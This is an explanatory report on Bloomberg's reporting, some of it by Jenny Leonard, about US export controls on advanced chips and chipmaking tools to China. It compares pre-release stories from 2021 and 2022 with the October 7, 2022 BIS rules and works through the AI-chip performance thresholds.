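# Jenny Leonard's Bloomberg reporting on the October 2022 US chip export rules

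## Jenny Leonard's beat and how US export controls on chips work

On October 7, 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips, parts for supercomputers and the equipment that makes advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency that writes and enforces US export controls, issued the rules to limit what China's military could gain from American computing technology. Four days earlier, Bloomberg News had published a report on their contents, co-written by Jenny Leonard, then one of its White House reporters. Advance word of such rules is valuable to anyone who can act on it, though acting on a wrong report can do harm. Under the main rule, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), goods already on the dock on October 7 could still leave for another month, so a supplier with a few days' notice had reason to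 hurry. Investors could work out which companies stood to lose Chinese sales. The Dutch and Japanese governments, which had been in talks with Washington for months about joining the controls, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), could learn how far the US would go without them.

### Leonard's career

Leonard came to chips through trade policy. She spent more than two years at Inside U.S. Trade, a specialist publication, where she was associate editor. In 2018 Talking Biz News, a site about business journalism, credited her with breaking stories on the first Trump administration's trade team, including one on the legal implications of Robert Lighthizer's nomination as US Trade Representative. Bloomberg hired her for its trade beat that May. *Bloomberg’s Leonard moves to Germany* (Roush, 2025) reported that she moved to the White House beat in 2021 and held it for about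 four years. She relocated to Germany in April 2025 and now covers economic statecraft, according to *Jenny Leonard*, a profile from the Brussels think tank Bruegel. Economic statecraft is governments' use of trade, sanctions and export controls for political ends. Four of the six stories on her Bloomberg Government author page from late 2025 have rare earths in the headline. China restricts exports of those minerals, much as the US restricts exports of chips.

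Leonard is a news reporter. Her stories include the positions of officials who want tighter controls and of companies that want looser ones, and are not evidence of her own views on AI risk or the controls.

### Chips, nodes and machines

A chip, or semiconductor, has billions of transistors, tiny switches that together perform calculations. Manufacturers group their production processes into generations, or nodes, named in nanometers (nm), billionths of a meter. A smaller number means a more advanced process. The leading edge went from 65 nm in 2005 to 3 nm in 2022, according to *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, a December 2024 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The number once measured the smallest features on the chip. By 2022 it no longer matched any physical measurement, partly because of marketing and partly because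 factories count differently, according to *Semiconductor Shakeup* (Chen, 2022). A node name in a news story is therefore only a rough label, and a regulator has to define it with further technical terms.

Logic chips process data and memory chips store it, so the October 7 rules use different criteria for each. They classify logic chips by node and transistor design. For DRAM, a computer's working memory, they use half-pitch, a spacing also measured in nanometers. For NAND flash, which keeps data when the power is off, they count layers. A report that gives one nanometer figure for "advanced chips" has probably described only part of such a rule.

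AI chips are logic chips built for the heavy calculation that AI systems need. Chen cited an estimate from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington think tank, that only nodes of 12 nm and below were suitable for the most complex neural networks. Older chips would take orders of magnitude more time, electricity and money to do the same work. Nvidia's leading data-center chip for AI in 2022 was the A100, and the company was about to begin full production of the more powerful H100.

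Chip factories depend on machines from a few suppliers: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns, are needed to make 7 nm chips at scale. In October 2022, to keep advanced chips from China, the United States blocked exports of both the finished chips and the equipment used to make them.

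### Licenses and lists

BIS's basic tool is the license requirement, which bars a company from exporting a given item to a given place or buyer without the government's permission. Companies apply to BIS, and officials from the Departments of Defense, Energy and State also review the applications. BIS must decide on an application or refer it to the president within 90 days of registering it.

How hard a license is to get depends on the review standard. An applicant has a real chance under case-by-case review, but under a presumption of denial, BIS assumes it will refuse unless the applicant provides enough evidence to overcome that presumption. "Will require a license" can therefore mean anything from extra paperwork to something close to a ban, so a report that omits the review standard leaves out much of the news.

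License requirements can depend on the item, how the buyer will use it, or who the buyer is. The best-known requirements based on the buyer come from the Entity List, the US list of foreign organizations to which exports need a license. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury controls the list. It can add a name by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one. BIS also keeps an Unverified List, which serves as a less serious warning and names foreign organizations whose use of US goods BIS has been unable to check.

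The most relevant Entity List case is Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading chipmaker. In December 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added SMIC and ten related companies to the list, citing evidence of dealings between SMIC and China's military industry. Every export to SMIC that fell under US regulations then needed a license. But the BIS notice, *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020), applied the presumption of denial only to items "uniquely required" for making chips at 10 nm and below, with license applications for all other items reviewed case by case.

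Much depended on the word "uniquely". The law firm Hughes Hubbard pointed out in *Commerce Adds Seventy-Seven Parties to Export Blacklist* that BIS had not specified which items it meant. Many machines can be used for several nodes, so a supplier could argue that a tool useful at both 14 nm and 7 nm was uniquely required for neither. By December 2021, US agencies were disputing how to treat SMIC. In the summer of 2022, news emerged that SMIC had shipped a batch of 7 nm chips, which surprised policymakers who had assumed it lacked the machines and the skill. Some experts doubted that it could make them cheaply in volume.

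Buyers named on a list can also get around it by having someone else buy for them. CSET reviewed Chinese military procurement records from March to December 2020 and found that almost all the AI chips the military acquired came from American companies, always through Chinese intermediaries. This is an argument for controlling chip exports to any buyer in China.

### Private letters and foreign factories

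BIS can also require a single company to get a license for certain exports without publishing anything, by sending it an is-informed letter. Each letter lists the goods or activities covered, the review standard and how to apply, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance to Industry on BIS Actions Identifying Transaction Parties of Diversion Risk* (2024). A company that exports without the license faces the same civil or criminal penalties as for violating any other license requirement.

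The notice is confidential, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, and it binds only the company that receives it, so BIS has no need to announce it. The public usually finds out when the recipient discloses it, as Nvidia did in a 2022 filing after BIS restricted the A100 and H100. A publicly traded company has a strong reason to disclose a letter that threatens large sales, but a private company or one with less at stake may say nothing, so there may be more letters than the public knows about. Reporters sometimes obtain the text. In June 2026 Commerce sent such a letter to the AI company Anthropic about two of its models. Anthropic objected publicly the same day, and Bloomberg published the letter four days later.

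BIS can issue letters quickly. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that they do not need formal sign-off from State, Defense and Energy (S&P Global, 2026). But letters can affect competitors unevenly. Nancy Fischer, a trade lawyer at Pillsbury, complained that a company with a letter may lose Chinese sales while a competitor without one keeps selling, in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023). BIS can end that imbalance by codifying the letters, which means turning them into a published rule that binds everyone. A letter is therefore a clue for reporters, since BIS may be testing on one company a restriction it plans to impose on a whole industry.

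Export controls that cover only goods leaving the United States have limited reach, as the first Trump administration learned after it put the Chinese telecoms company Huawei on the Entity List in 2019. Suppliers "basically said their goods weren't U.S. exports" because the goods had never left American shores, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told The Wire China. In 2020 the administration used the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology or equipment. It could then stop the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from selling chips to Huawei, even if the chips had never been in the United States.

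The version for advanced computing chips in the October 7 rules has two conditions. The item must be the direct product of certain US technology or software, or come from a plant whose major equipment is such a product. The seller must also know, or have reason to know, that the item is headed for China. If both conditions hold, the item counts as if it were American and needs a license. American tools are so common in chip factories that few makers of advanced chips anywhere can assume they are outside the rule.

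### Who knows a rule before its release

US agencies normally publish a proposed rule, collect comments and then issue a final rule. BIS issued the October 7 rules on chips as an interim final rule, which takes effect before public comment is complete. The first parts took effect on October 7 and the last on October 21, while comments were open until December 12. A 2018 statute exempts export controls from the usual notice period. BIS told GAO that it used an interim final rule partly to prevent stockpiling, which Chinese buyers could have done during a comment period.

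The public therefore had no draft to read and had to rely on letters that companies disclosed, press reports, and a September speech by the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, that BIS later described as a preview.

Commerce alone drafts export control rules, but the push for these came from the National Security Council, the White House staff that coordinates foreign and defense policy. Several former officials named Tarun Chhabra, who worked there, as a key architect of the controls and said Chhabra got Commerce, Defense, Energy and State to agree on them. President Biden had approved the controls by early 2022, according to The Wire China. BIS officials told GAO that they began work on the rule that spring, using information the council had sent in January. The two accounts are consistent if Biden approved the controls before BIS started drafting. In that case, people in several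 agencies knew the direction of the policy more than half a year before it was published.

More people learned of the rule as the text took shape. Energy Department specialists advised on the technology. The Office of Management and Budget, which reviews new regulations for the White House, sent the proposed text to Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Justice, State and the Treasury. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) consulted an advisory committee that includes industry representatives, and it asked experts at companies how to set technical limits. It also briefed close allies, according to its press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). Few of these people would have seen the whole text, though many could describe a piece of it. Outside the process, trade lawyers at ArentFox Schiff had noticed that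 BIS's regulation writers were hard to reach for two weeks, and they wrote in *US Drops New Export Controls* (2022), on the rule's release, that they now understood why.

Reporters on this beat mostly have to attribute what they learn to "people familiar with the matter", because officials who discuss unpublished rules risk their jobs and companies do not want to anger the agency that decides on their licenses. The phrase means that more than one person claimed direct or close knowledge and that the news organization found them credible enough to print. Readers cannot tell from it whether the sources work for Commerce, the Pentagon or a chip company, whether they read the draft or heard about it in a meeting, whether two of them got the story from the same colleague, or why they talked. Sources may hope that publicity will reopen an argument they lost inside government, or make a decision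 they favored harder to reverse.

The Wire China, for example, cites four former officials for its report of a months-long debate over chip thresholds in the 2023 update to the rules. It relies on only one person for the more striking claim that Commerce wanted to let Nvidia sell a fairly capable chip to China and that the other agencies and the White House refused. The first claim is much better supported. Readers also can't tell whether the single source came from the side that prevailed, which would have had an interest in making Commerce look soft.

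Timing and wording help a little in judging a report based on anonymous sources. A draft rule can change much more in six months than in four days, and a reporter who writes "is considering" commits to far less than one who writes "plans to". Specifics help more, because anyone can compare a node, a company name or a legal device such as the foreign direct product rule with the Federal Register once the rule is out. Almost no outcome could contradict a source who says only that the government will get tougher on China.

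## Establishing what was reported before the rules, December 2021 to August 2022

Four Bloomberg stories covered US chip policy as it became stricter before the October 7 rules, but Leonard's byline is confirmed on only the first. She and Ian King wrote that story in December 2021, about a proposal to tighten the limits on SMIC. The other three stories date from June, July and the end of August 2022. Their reprints either name no main author or credit only Bloomberg, so the stories can be credited only to Bloomberg, though Leonard may have worked on them.

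The stories also differ in how much Bloomberg had to find out for itself. The December story relied on unnamed people for its main claim. By late July, makers of chipmaking equipment were confirming new restrictions to investors, and in August Nvidia used a securities filing to disclose new restrictions it faced, so any news outlet could have reported those facts.

### December 2021: a tighter test for SMIC

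Leonard and King (2021) reported in *Shares of China's largest chipmaker sink to lowest close* that the Biden administration was considering tougher sanctions on SMIC, citing "people familiar with the situation" who asked for anonymity because the deliberations were private. Fortune's copy of the article, dated December 15, includes that day's 6.4% fall in SMIC's Hong Kong shares and a complaint from the Chinese foreign ministry, so Bloomberg must have published an earlier version.

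According to the sources, the National Security Council would meet that Thursday with deputies from Commerce, Defense, State and Energy. One proposal would change a few words in the restrictions on SMIC. Since December 2020, BIS had presumed it would deny licenses for equipment "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm and below. The new test would be whether the equipment was "capable for use" in making advanced chips.

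Suppose Lam Research wanted to sell SMIC an etching machine, which carves circuit patterns into silicon, and the machine worked equally well for 28 nm and 10 nm chips. Under "uniquely required", Lam could argue that BIS should review the application case by case because factories also used the machine for 28 nm chips. If BIS approved the sale, it would have to trust SMIC not to use the machine for 10 nm chips. Under "capable for use", BIS would presumably start from denial because the machine could make 10 nm chips, even if SMIC planned to use it only for car parts.

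About 90% of equipment is compatible from one generation to the next, according to the Taipei Times' *US expands China chip ban*, a reprint of Bloomberg's story from the following July. On that figure, the existing wording covered perhaps a tenth of the machines in a 10 nm factory, while the proposed wording would also have covered most of the machines in factories one generation behind. That is why Leonard and King could write that a change of two or three words might leave Applied Materials, KLA and Lam's sales to SMIC "severely limited".

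Their account of the existing rule was slightly imprecise. They wrote that "uniquely required" machinery could not be exported, when a supplier could in theory overcome the presumption of denial. They did not give the 10 nm threshold or mention that SMIC already needed a license for everything else under US regulations. This doesn't undermine the main claim, but readers also needed the BIS notice to know how far the proposal would go.

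The story also reported a disagreement between agencies. The Defense Department and the National Security Council wanted the United States to make the change on its own. Commerce wanted to coordinate first with other countries that produced the same technology, because it worried that Tokyo Electron and rivals in South Korea and Taiwan would take over the sales that American companies gave up.

Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, had made much the same argument on the record a week earlier, at a roundtable with Bloomberg reporters and editors in New York. She said American controls would not be effective if China could get the equipment from an ally. She also warned against "overly broad" measures that would deprive companies of the revenue they needed for research and development. An agreement with Japan and the Netherlands would address her first objection, but American companies would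 still lose revenue under it.

Only the Commerce side of the reported split, not the Defense and National Security Council side, has a named source. The council's spokeswoman declined to comment, and Commerce would not discuss talks between agencies. Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman from Texas, had pressed for the SMIC change for about a year. He said the change had nothing to do with the chip shortage then holding up production of cars and phones, and that the issue was whether to sell China's military the tools to make advanced chips.

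Leonard and King made few claims about the outcome. They wrote that the administration "is considering" a change, that "one proposal" would alter the wording, and that agreement between agencies "might not be easy". The story would still have been right if the deputies had met and dropped the idea. Later accounts support its timing. The Wire China reported that Biden had approved the controls by early 2022. Leonard and King were therefore describing an ongoing argument within weeks of a major decision, and the White House staff were on the side that eventually prevailed.

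### June 2022: China's equipment orders

Chinese orders for chipmaking equipment from overseas suppliers rose 58% in 2021, according to the industry body SEMI, and China was the biggest market for the second year running. Bloomberg's June story began with the 58% figure, which had been public since April. TTNews' copy, *China’s Chipmaking Power Grows Despite US Effort to Counter It*, has no main byline, but a line at the end credits Mark Gurman and Yuan Gao with assistance.

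Bloomberg supplied most of the context for the 58% growth in China's orders. Worldwide orders rose 44% in the same year because of the chip shortage. Ajit Manocha, the head of SEMI, said that multinational companies with factories in China accounted for more than 40% of equipment spending there, and that most of the capacity at China's contract chipmakers was for older technologies. The 58% is good evidence that China was buying a lot of machines, but much weaker evidence that Chinese companies were catching up in the most advanced chips.

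Some of the buying may also have been a response to US policy. Gaurav Gupta, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, said Beijing was encouraging chipmakers to buy what they could before Washington imposed more restrictions. "Even if they require one tool, they will order three or four," he said. If he was right, reports that the administration was considering tighter controls gave Chinese buyers another reason to stock up.

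Some American chipmakers complained instead that Chinese companies were paying above-market prices for equipment, which made it harder to equip new factories in the United States. In April, Raimondo summoned the chief executives of Applied Materials, Lam and KLA to explain their supply data and answer accusations of favoring Chinese customers, according to "people familiar with the matter". Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, and Brian Deese, the director of the National Economic Council, also attended. The executives provided more data in later meetings and "appear to have convinced" Raimondo that there was no foul play.

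Commerce then decided not to intervene in the market. Bloomberg relied on one person familiar with the process for the finding that Chinese buyers had not paid to jump the queue, but Raimondo defended the decision on the record. She said that selling a commodity product to a Chinese company was "in and of itself not problematic" and that she would act if she found evidence of preferential treatment. She did not think anyone wanted the government to "micromanage" private supply chains when nothing was wrong.

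Bloomberg took this as a sign that Commerce "appears unwilling to crack down harder on Beijing". That was a poor forecast, since BIS was already working on the October rule, and Sullivan, whose staff had pushed for it, was at the April meeting. Raimondo's quoted remarks don't contradict this, because she was answering a narrower question about whether suppliers were treating Chinese buyers better than American ones. But readers could easily have concluded that no broad controls were coming.

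Further down, Bloomberg noted that Saif Khan, technology director at the National Security Council, had argued for stringent controls on chipmaking equipment before he joined the administration. He wrote then that their purpose was to make it difficult for China to produce advanced chips at all. Khan did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment. His earlier writing, together with the split that Leonard and King had described in December, suggested that the next move might come from the White House.

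The story also included a warning about the US acting alone. All the major US equipment makers had indicated they could build capacity abroad to avoid US sanctions, and Tokyo Electron, which faced fewer restrictions, had reported the strongest growth in China.

### July 2022: the limit moves from 10 nm to 14 nm

According to a timeline by the Chinese technology site TechNode, Bloomberg reported in early July that US officials were asking the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling older lithography machines to China, and were also pressing Japan. Commerce had favored this allied approach. Within weeks, though, it emerged that Commerce had also tightened the limits on American suppliers on its own.

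On a July 27 call with investors, a Morgan Stanley analyst cited recent press coverage and asked Lam Research (2022) what it knew about possible export controls for advanced logic chips. Tim Archer, its chief executive, replied that the company had recently been "notified" of broader restrictions on shipments to Chinese factories operating below 14 nm. The next day KLA (2022) confirmed that it had also received a notification.

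Bloomberg attributed the confirmation to Rick Wallace, KLA's chief executive, but in the transcript of the call, Bren Higgins, the chief financial officer, gives the answer. Bloomberg's report was right in substance, but it credited the wrong executive unless Wallace said the same thing elsewhere that day.

TechNode (2022) dates Bloomberg's story to July 29, and the Taipei Times reprint credits only Bloomberg. Most of the story came from the two companies' calls. Bloomberg added, citing "people familiar with the matter", that all US equipment makers had received letters from Commerce in the previous few weeks. This was the most valuable addition, because two companies' disclosures could not show that Commerce was restricting the whole American industry. The letters look like is-informed letters.

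The descriptions of the new limit do not quite agree.

| Source | Chips affected | Factories affected |
|---|---|---|
| Lam Research, on its call | Below 14 nm, with a focus on foundries | Assumed to be all such factories in China |
| KLA, on its call | Below 14 nm, in development and production | China |
| Unnamed sources in the Taipei Times reprint | 14 nm and below | Chinese firms |

The difference between "below 14 nm" and "14 nm and below" was important for SMIC, which Caixin's *U.S. Expands Ban on Sales of Chipmaking Gear to China* (2022) identified as the only Chinese company then producing at 14 nm. Under the first wording, SMIC could still have bought equipment for its existing 14 nm lines, while the second would have extended the new license requirement to that equipment. Bloomberg used both wordings in the same story without pointing out the conflict.

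It was also unclear whether the restriction covered foreign-owned factories. Bloomberg wrote that it "likely" extended to plants run by TSMC. Lam's executives told investors they would assume it applied to all work below 14 nm in China, which supports that reading, though they too were interpreting a new letter. TSMC's most advanced technology in China was 16 nm, which both versions allowed. The immediate target was SMIC, and the limit would affect TSMC only if it wanted to bring more advanced production to China.

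The reports did not settle the question from December either. Archer spoke of factories operating below 14 nm and Higgins of development and production at that level, while Bloomberg wrote in one place of equipment that "can make" such chips and in another of equipment "for manufacturing" them. Bloomberg's first phrase resembles "capable for use". Under the second, the test depends on what the buyer does with the machine, so a supplier could still sell the same machine for making older chips. Without the letter, outsiders could not tell whether Commerce had adopted the broad test that Leonard and King had described.

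Archer understood the change to be aimed at foundries, which make logic chips for other companies, and Bloomberg reported that it excluded memory chips. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said Commerce had already refused many licenses at 14 nm, so the letters would have little financial effect and were partly an attempt to look tough on China.

The claim about money has decent support. Higgins expected no material effect on KLA's business over the next 12 months. Lam would not say how much business it had planned below 14 nm, but its forecast for the September quarter, which accounted for the restriction, was $4.9 billion, above the record $4.64 billion it had just reported. The claim about motive lacks such support. Commerce said it aimed to impair China's efforts to make advanced semiconductors, and a company reassuring its investors or an official who thought the policy too weak might have preferred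 to call it a gesture.

### August 2022: Nvidia and AMD

On August 26, 2022, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license, effective immediately, to export its A100 and H100 chips to China or Russia. Nvidia disclosed this in a securities filing on August 31. Mejia (2022), in *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements*, reproduced the filing's main paragraph and credited Reuters with reporting the news first. *Trade Matters* (2022), a newsletter from the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, identified the notice as an is-informed letter under the rules on military end use.

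Bloomberg was therefore reporting on a public document. Caixin's reprint of Bloomberg's *Nvidia Declines on Warning That China Restriction May Hurt Sales* (2022) names no reporter, and the next day's follow-up, *Nvidia Tumbles After New US Rule Threatens Chip Exports to China* (2022), is bylined only "Bloomberg News". The first story correctly stated that sales to Chinese customers would require US approval. Other outlets went further, including Reuters, where Nellis and Lee (2022) wrote in *U.S. officials order Nvidia to halt sales of top AI chips* that officials had told Nvidia to stop exporting the chips. Nvidia's filing described a license requirement, though the practical effect may have been a halt.

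The most important part of the filing was that the license requirement also covered any future Nvidia chip that roughly matched or exceeded the A100 in both peak performance, which is how fast the chip can calculate, and the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. The second measure matters because companies train large AI models on many chips working together, and slow connections leave the chips waiting for data. Systems containing the restricted chips also needed a license, as did technology to support or develop them.

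The thresholds were technical, so officials could apply them to other companies' products, and Nvidia could not avoid them by renaming the A100 or releasing a faster successor. But a chip had to reach both thresholds to be covered, so one with the A100's computing power and slower connections would not be. Nvidia immediately said it would try to satisfy Chinese customers with alternative products, and in September it told Caixin and other media that these would include chips with its latest architecture, according to TechNode.

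Nvidia estimated that it could lose up to $400 million in sales in the third quarter of fiscal 2023, about 7% of the $5.93 billion in revenue it later reported for that quarter in its *CFO Commentary on Third Quarter Fiscal 2023 Results*. It would lose those sales only if customers rejected the alternatives and the government did not grant licenses in time, so Bloomberg's wording that the restrictions "may cost" Nvidia this much was fair.

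On September 1, Nvidia announced that the government had temporarily allowed it to carry out the exports needed to continue developing the H100. It could also support US customers of the A100 until March 1, 2023. Until September 1, 2023, it could fill orders and handle logistics for both chips through its Hong Kong facility, according to the filing quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Gets US Govt Approval for H100 Circuit Exports* (2022).

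The longer Bloomberg story wrongly tied the September 2023 date and the Hong Kong facility to the transfer of technology for H100 development. In the quoted filing, they apply to orders and logistics. The story described the purpose of the permissions more accurately. Nvidia had no license to sell to Chinese customers, and the permissions probably did not allow sales to the large Chinese data-center operators that bought the most chips of this type. Instead, the government let Nvidia use its Chinese engineers and operations to finish the H100. Matt Ramsay, an analyst at Cowen, thought that failing to finish it would do far more damage than the lost quarterly sales.

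AMD, Nvidia's main rival in these chips, had received a similar notice. A spokesman told Reuters that the notice would stop exports of the MI250 to China, but that AMD believed its older MI100 was unaffected. The company expected no material impact. Intel told Bloomberg that nothing had changed for its business and that no new export control rules had been published, which corrected headlines about a "new US rule", including Bloomberg's own. Mayer Brown's *Recent Actions by Commerce Department Reiterates Increased Enforcement of Export Restrictions* (2022) explained that the restrictions applied only to companies that had received notices.

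Companies had probably received more such notices than they had disclosed. Mayer Brown cited an anonymous source in the New York Times who said that makers of tools or design software had received similar letters in recent weeks. Commerce told Reuters that it was taking a "comprehensive approach" to further action on technologies, their uses and their users, but would not describe the changes. Mayer Brown expected any broader rule to go through notice and comment, but BIS skipped that step.

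## Checking the October 3 report against the October 7 rules

Checking a news story against a rule means splitting the story into claims that could each be right or wrong independently, looking for the clause in the rule that matches each one, and marking the claim borne out, partly borne out or absent. Whether a claim was already public is a separate question, because a reporter can be right by repeating a company's securities filing without finding out anything new.

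Leonard, King and Martin (2022) published their story on October 3, citing "people with knowledge of the situation". The White House and the Commerce Department declined to comment. Digitimes, a Taiwanese technology outlet, reprinted a longer text of Bloomberg's *US to announce new limits on chip technology exports to China*, which contains seven claims specific enough to check.

| Claim on October 3 | What the rules contain | Result | Public before October 3? |
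|---|---|---|---|
| Release that week | Release on Friday, October 7 | Borne out | Only the month |
| Guidance to single companies becomes general rules | Limits on chips and factories that bind every exporter | Borne out | Yes |
| Limit at "14nm or better" | 16/14 nm or less, or any non-planar logic chip | Partly borne out | Yes |
| Ban on tools for logic and memory production | License requirement for factories past set limits | Partly borne out | Yes, as an option under discussion |
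| Limits on chips for AI and supercomputing | Performance threshold for chips, license requirement for supercomputer parts | Borne out | AI chips only |
| Nvidia and AMD restrictions codified | A threshold that applies to any company's chips | Borne out | Yes |
| Foreign direct product rule covers more Chinese entities | 28 entities, plus two broader rules | Borne out | No |

### Where the story and the rules differ

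Bloomberg took more of a risk on timing than its rivals, because a delay into the following week would have made only its report wrong. Leonard and her colleagues wrote that Commerce "will roll out a package of rules this week". The New York Times, in a story reprinted by The Japan Times, and Nakashima and Whalen (2022), in the Washington Post, wrote only that the rules could come "as soon as this week". The announcement did slip within the week. Le Tollec (2022), in *Further Export Controls on Semiconductor Technology for China coming this Week*, a note from the law firm Sheppard Mullin, expected it on Thursday and then added an update moving it to Friday morning.

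The 14 nm figure was slightly too low. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) set the limit for logic chips at "16/14 nanometers or less". The rule also covered any logic chip with a non-planar architecture, in which the transistors stand up from the silicon instead of lying flat. Chipmakers generally moved to that design at around 16 and 14 nm, so the two tests mostly cover the same factories, but the design test doesn't depend on what a company calls its node. TSMC's most advanced technology in China was 16 nm, so anyone who took Bloomberg's number literally would have thought TSMC's production there was outside the rule.

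On tools, the story erred in the other direction, describing the restrictions as broader than they turned out to be. Leonard and her colleagues expected the measures to include "prohibiting the sale of tools for logic and memory chip production in China". Read literally, that would cover tools for making even simple chips, such as those in washing machines. The rule applies only to factories that make logic chips past the limit above, NAND memory with 128 layers or more, or DRAM with a half-pitch of 18 nm or less. It also requires a license instead of banning sales outright. BIS presumes denial if the factory is Chinese-owned, and decides case by case if the owner has its headquarters in the United States or in one of a list of friendly countries. The story's mention of memory was still useful, because the July letters to toolmakers had reportedly left memory chips out.

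BIS controls the tools in two ways. It lists eleven kinds of deposition equipment, machines that lay down thin films of metals such as cobalt and tungsten, and requires a license to send them to anyone in China. It also requires a license for any item covered by US export regulations, even a spare valve, if the exporter knows it will be used to develop or make chips at a factory whose chips exceed the limits. An exporter who doesn't know what the factory makes still needs a license for chipmaking equipment, materials, software and technology.

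The claim about supercomputing corresponds to a license requirement based on use. Many ordinary chips and computers below the threshold for advanced AI chips also need a license if the exporter knows they are going into a supercomputer. BIS defines a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100 petaflops with 64-bit numbers (double precision), or 200 with 32-bit numbers (single precision), within 41,600 cubic feet. That is enough space for about 400 racks of the size BIS gives as an example. A petaflop is 1,000 teraflops, or a thousand trillion calculations per second. About 5,100 Nvidia A100 chips would reach the double-precision limit, based on Nvidia's highest figure of 19.5 teraflops per chip.

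The foreign direct product claim was right but too narrow. BIS extended the rule to 28 organizations already on the Entity List, including the AI companies SenseTime and Megvii, the chip designer Phytium and seven national supercomputing centers, but not SMIC. BIS also wrote two foreign direct product rules that don't depend on the buyer's name. One covers advanced chips going to anyone in China, and the other covers goods for any Chinese supercomputer. Nakashima and Whalen described the advanced chip rule correctly on October 3. That rule was more important than the one for listed organizations because buyers easily get around lists of names.

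### Working out the AI chip threshold

A chip needs a license for export to China if it meets both a computing limit and a communication limit. The rule doesn't name the A100 or any other product.

BIS measures computing by multiplying the number of operations the chip can perform each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The limit is 4,800. Including the bit length lets BIS compare a chip that handles short numbers quickly with one that handles longer numbers more slowly. BIS measures communication by adding up the data the chip can exchange with other chips each second in both directions, leaving out data exchanged with its working memory. The limit is 600 gigabytes per second.

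In its data sheet for the A100, NVIDIA lists 624 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers and 312 trillion with 16-bit numbers:

- 624 × 8 = 4,992
- 312 × 16 = 4,992

The A100 is 4% over the computing limit. Its NVLink connection, which joins it to other Nvidia chips, runs at exactly 600 gigabytes per second, and its standard PCIe connection adds another 64. The chip therefore reaches both the computing and connection-speed limits and needs an export license.

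The data sheet also gives a higher figure of 1,248 trillion 8-bit operations, which would double the result to 9,984. That figure is for sparse calculations, where the chip saves time by skipping zeros, and BIS counts only dense ones. Using the sparse figure doesn't change the conclusion for the A100, which exceeds the computing limit either way. But a chip rated at 400 trillion dense and 800 trillion sparse operations would score 6,400 instead of 3,200, and a reader would wrongly conclude that it exceeded the limit.

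Nvidia offered Chinese customers the A800 as an alternative to the A100. According to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports*, the two chips had the same or nearly the same key specifications, apart from the interconnect.

| | A100 | A800 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations × bit length | 4,992 | About 4,992 | 4,800 |
| Link to other chips (GB per second) | 600 | 400 | 600 |
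| License needed for China under this test? | Yes | No | |

The 400 figure comes from a Chinese distributor's website, which Reuters cited in a November 2022 story carried by The Express Tribune. Adding 64 for PCIe brings the total to 464, which is below 600. The A800 still exceeded the computing limit, but it didn't need a license because the requirement applied only to chips that reached both limits. Nvidia said the chip "cannot be programmed to exceed" the government's test. It needed to give that assurance because the rule also covers chips that customers could reprogram to reach 600. Fortune (2023) reported that the administration moved to close the gap in October 2023.

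Leonard and her colleagues gave no performance figures, so nobody could have predicted from their story that the rules would allow a chip like the A800. Nvidia's August filing was a better guide because it included a two-part test based on the A100.

### What the story left out

The October 3 report's largest omission was the restriction on "US persons", a term that includes American citizens, permanent residents and companies. From October 12, they needed a license to support advanced chip factories in China, even when the goods involved were outside US export regulations. An American engineer, for example, needed a license to service a Japanese machine in a Chinese 14 nm factory. Existing controls of this kind mostly applied when people knew they were contributing to a weapons program. BIS argued that China's policy of merging civilian and military industry made that too hard to know, so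 it required a license regardless of what they knew. The New York Times story didn't mention this restriction either.

Bloomberg also missed a second rule released the same day, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added 31 organizations to the Unverified List and removed nine. A new policy gave foreign governments 60 days to allow a requested check on a company before BIS put that company on the Unverified List. After another 60 days without cooperation, BIS could begin moving the company to the Entity List. The Financial Times (2022) had reported the outline of this rule on October 4, citing one person, so the information was obtainable a day after Bloomberg published.

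Several narrower provisions were also missing from the October 3 report. Exporters needed a license to supply parts for chipmaking machines that China was developing itself. Chinese companies that had used American software to develop production technology for advanced chips needed a license to send that technology abroad, which would make it harder for them to have a foreign factory make the chips. A temporary license, valid until April 7, 2023, let companies from outside China and certain other countries keep assembling and testing restricted products in China for customers elsewhere.

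The story also did not mention that the rules would take effect in stages. The controls on chipmaking equipment and factories began on October 7, the restrictions on US persons on October 12, and the limits on AI chips and supercomputers on October 21. Nvidia and AMD were already bound by their letters, so the October 21 date gave two extra weeks only to competitors without a letter.

### How the December 2021 argument came out

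The October 7 rules were closer to the Defense Department's wish to act alone, as Leonard and King had described it, than to Commerce's wish to bring in allies first. BIS called the new chip control "unilateral", but promised to replace American controls with multilateral ones if the countries that coordinate export controls adopted them. The case-by-case review for allied companies' factories also reflects some of Commerce's concerns.

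The rules did little to address Commerce's worry that foreign toolmakers would take sales from American ones. The new foreign direct product rules cover advanced chips, supercomputer parts and goods for the 28 listed organizations, but generally not a machine that Tokyo Electron builds in Japan for an ordinary Chinese chip factory. The restriction on US persons would make it harder for a foreign supplier to use American staff, though a company with enough engineers of other nationalities could use them instead.

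BIS also went further than the change of wording that Leonard and King had reported, which would have made licensing depend on what a machine can do. The October 7 rules make it depend on which factory will receive the machine. If a Chinese-owned factory makes 14 nm chips, BIS applies a presumption of denial to the license application, even if the buyer wants the machine only for the factory's 28 nm line. This applies to every such factory in China, while the 2021 proposal covered only SMIC.

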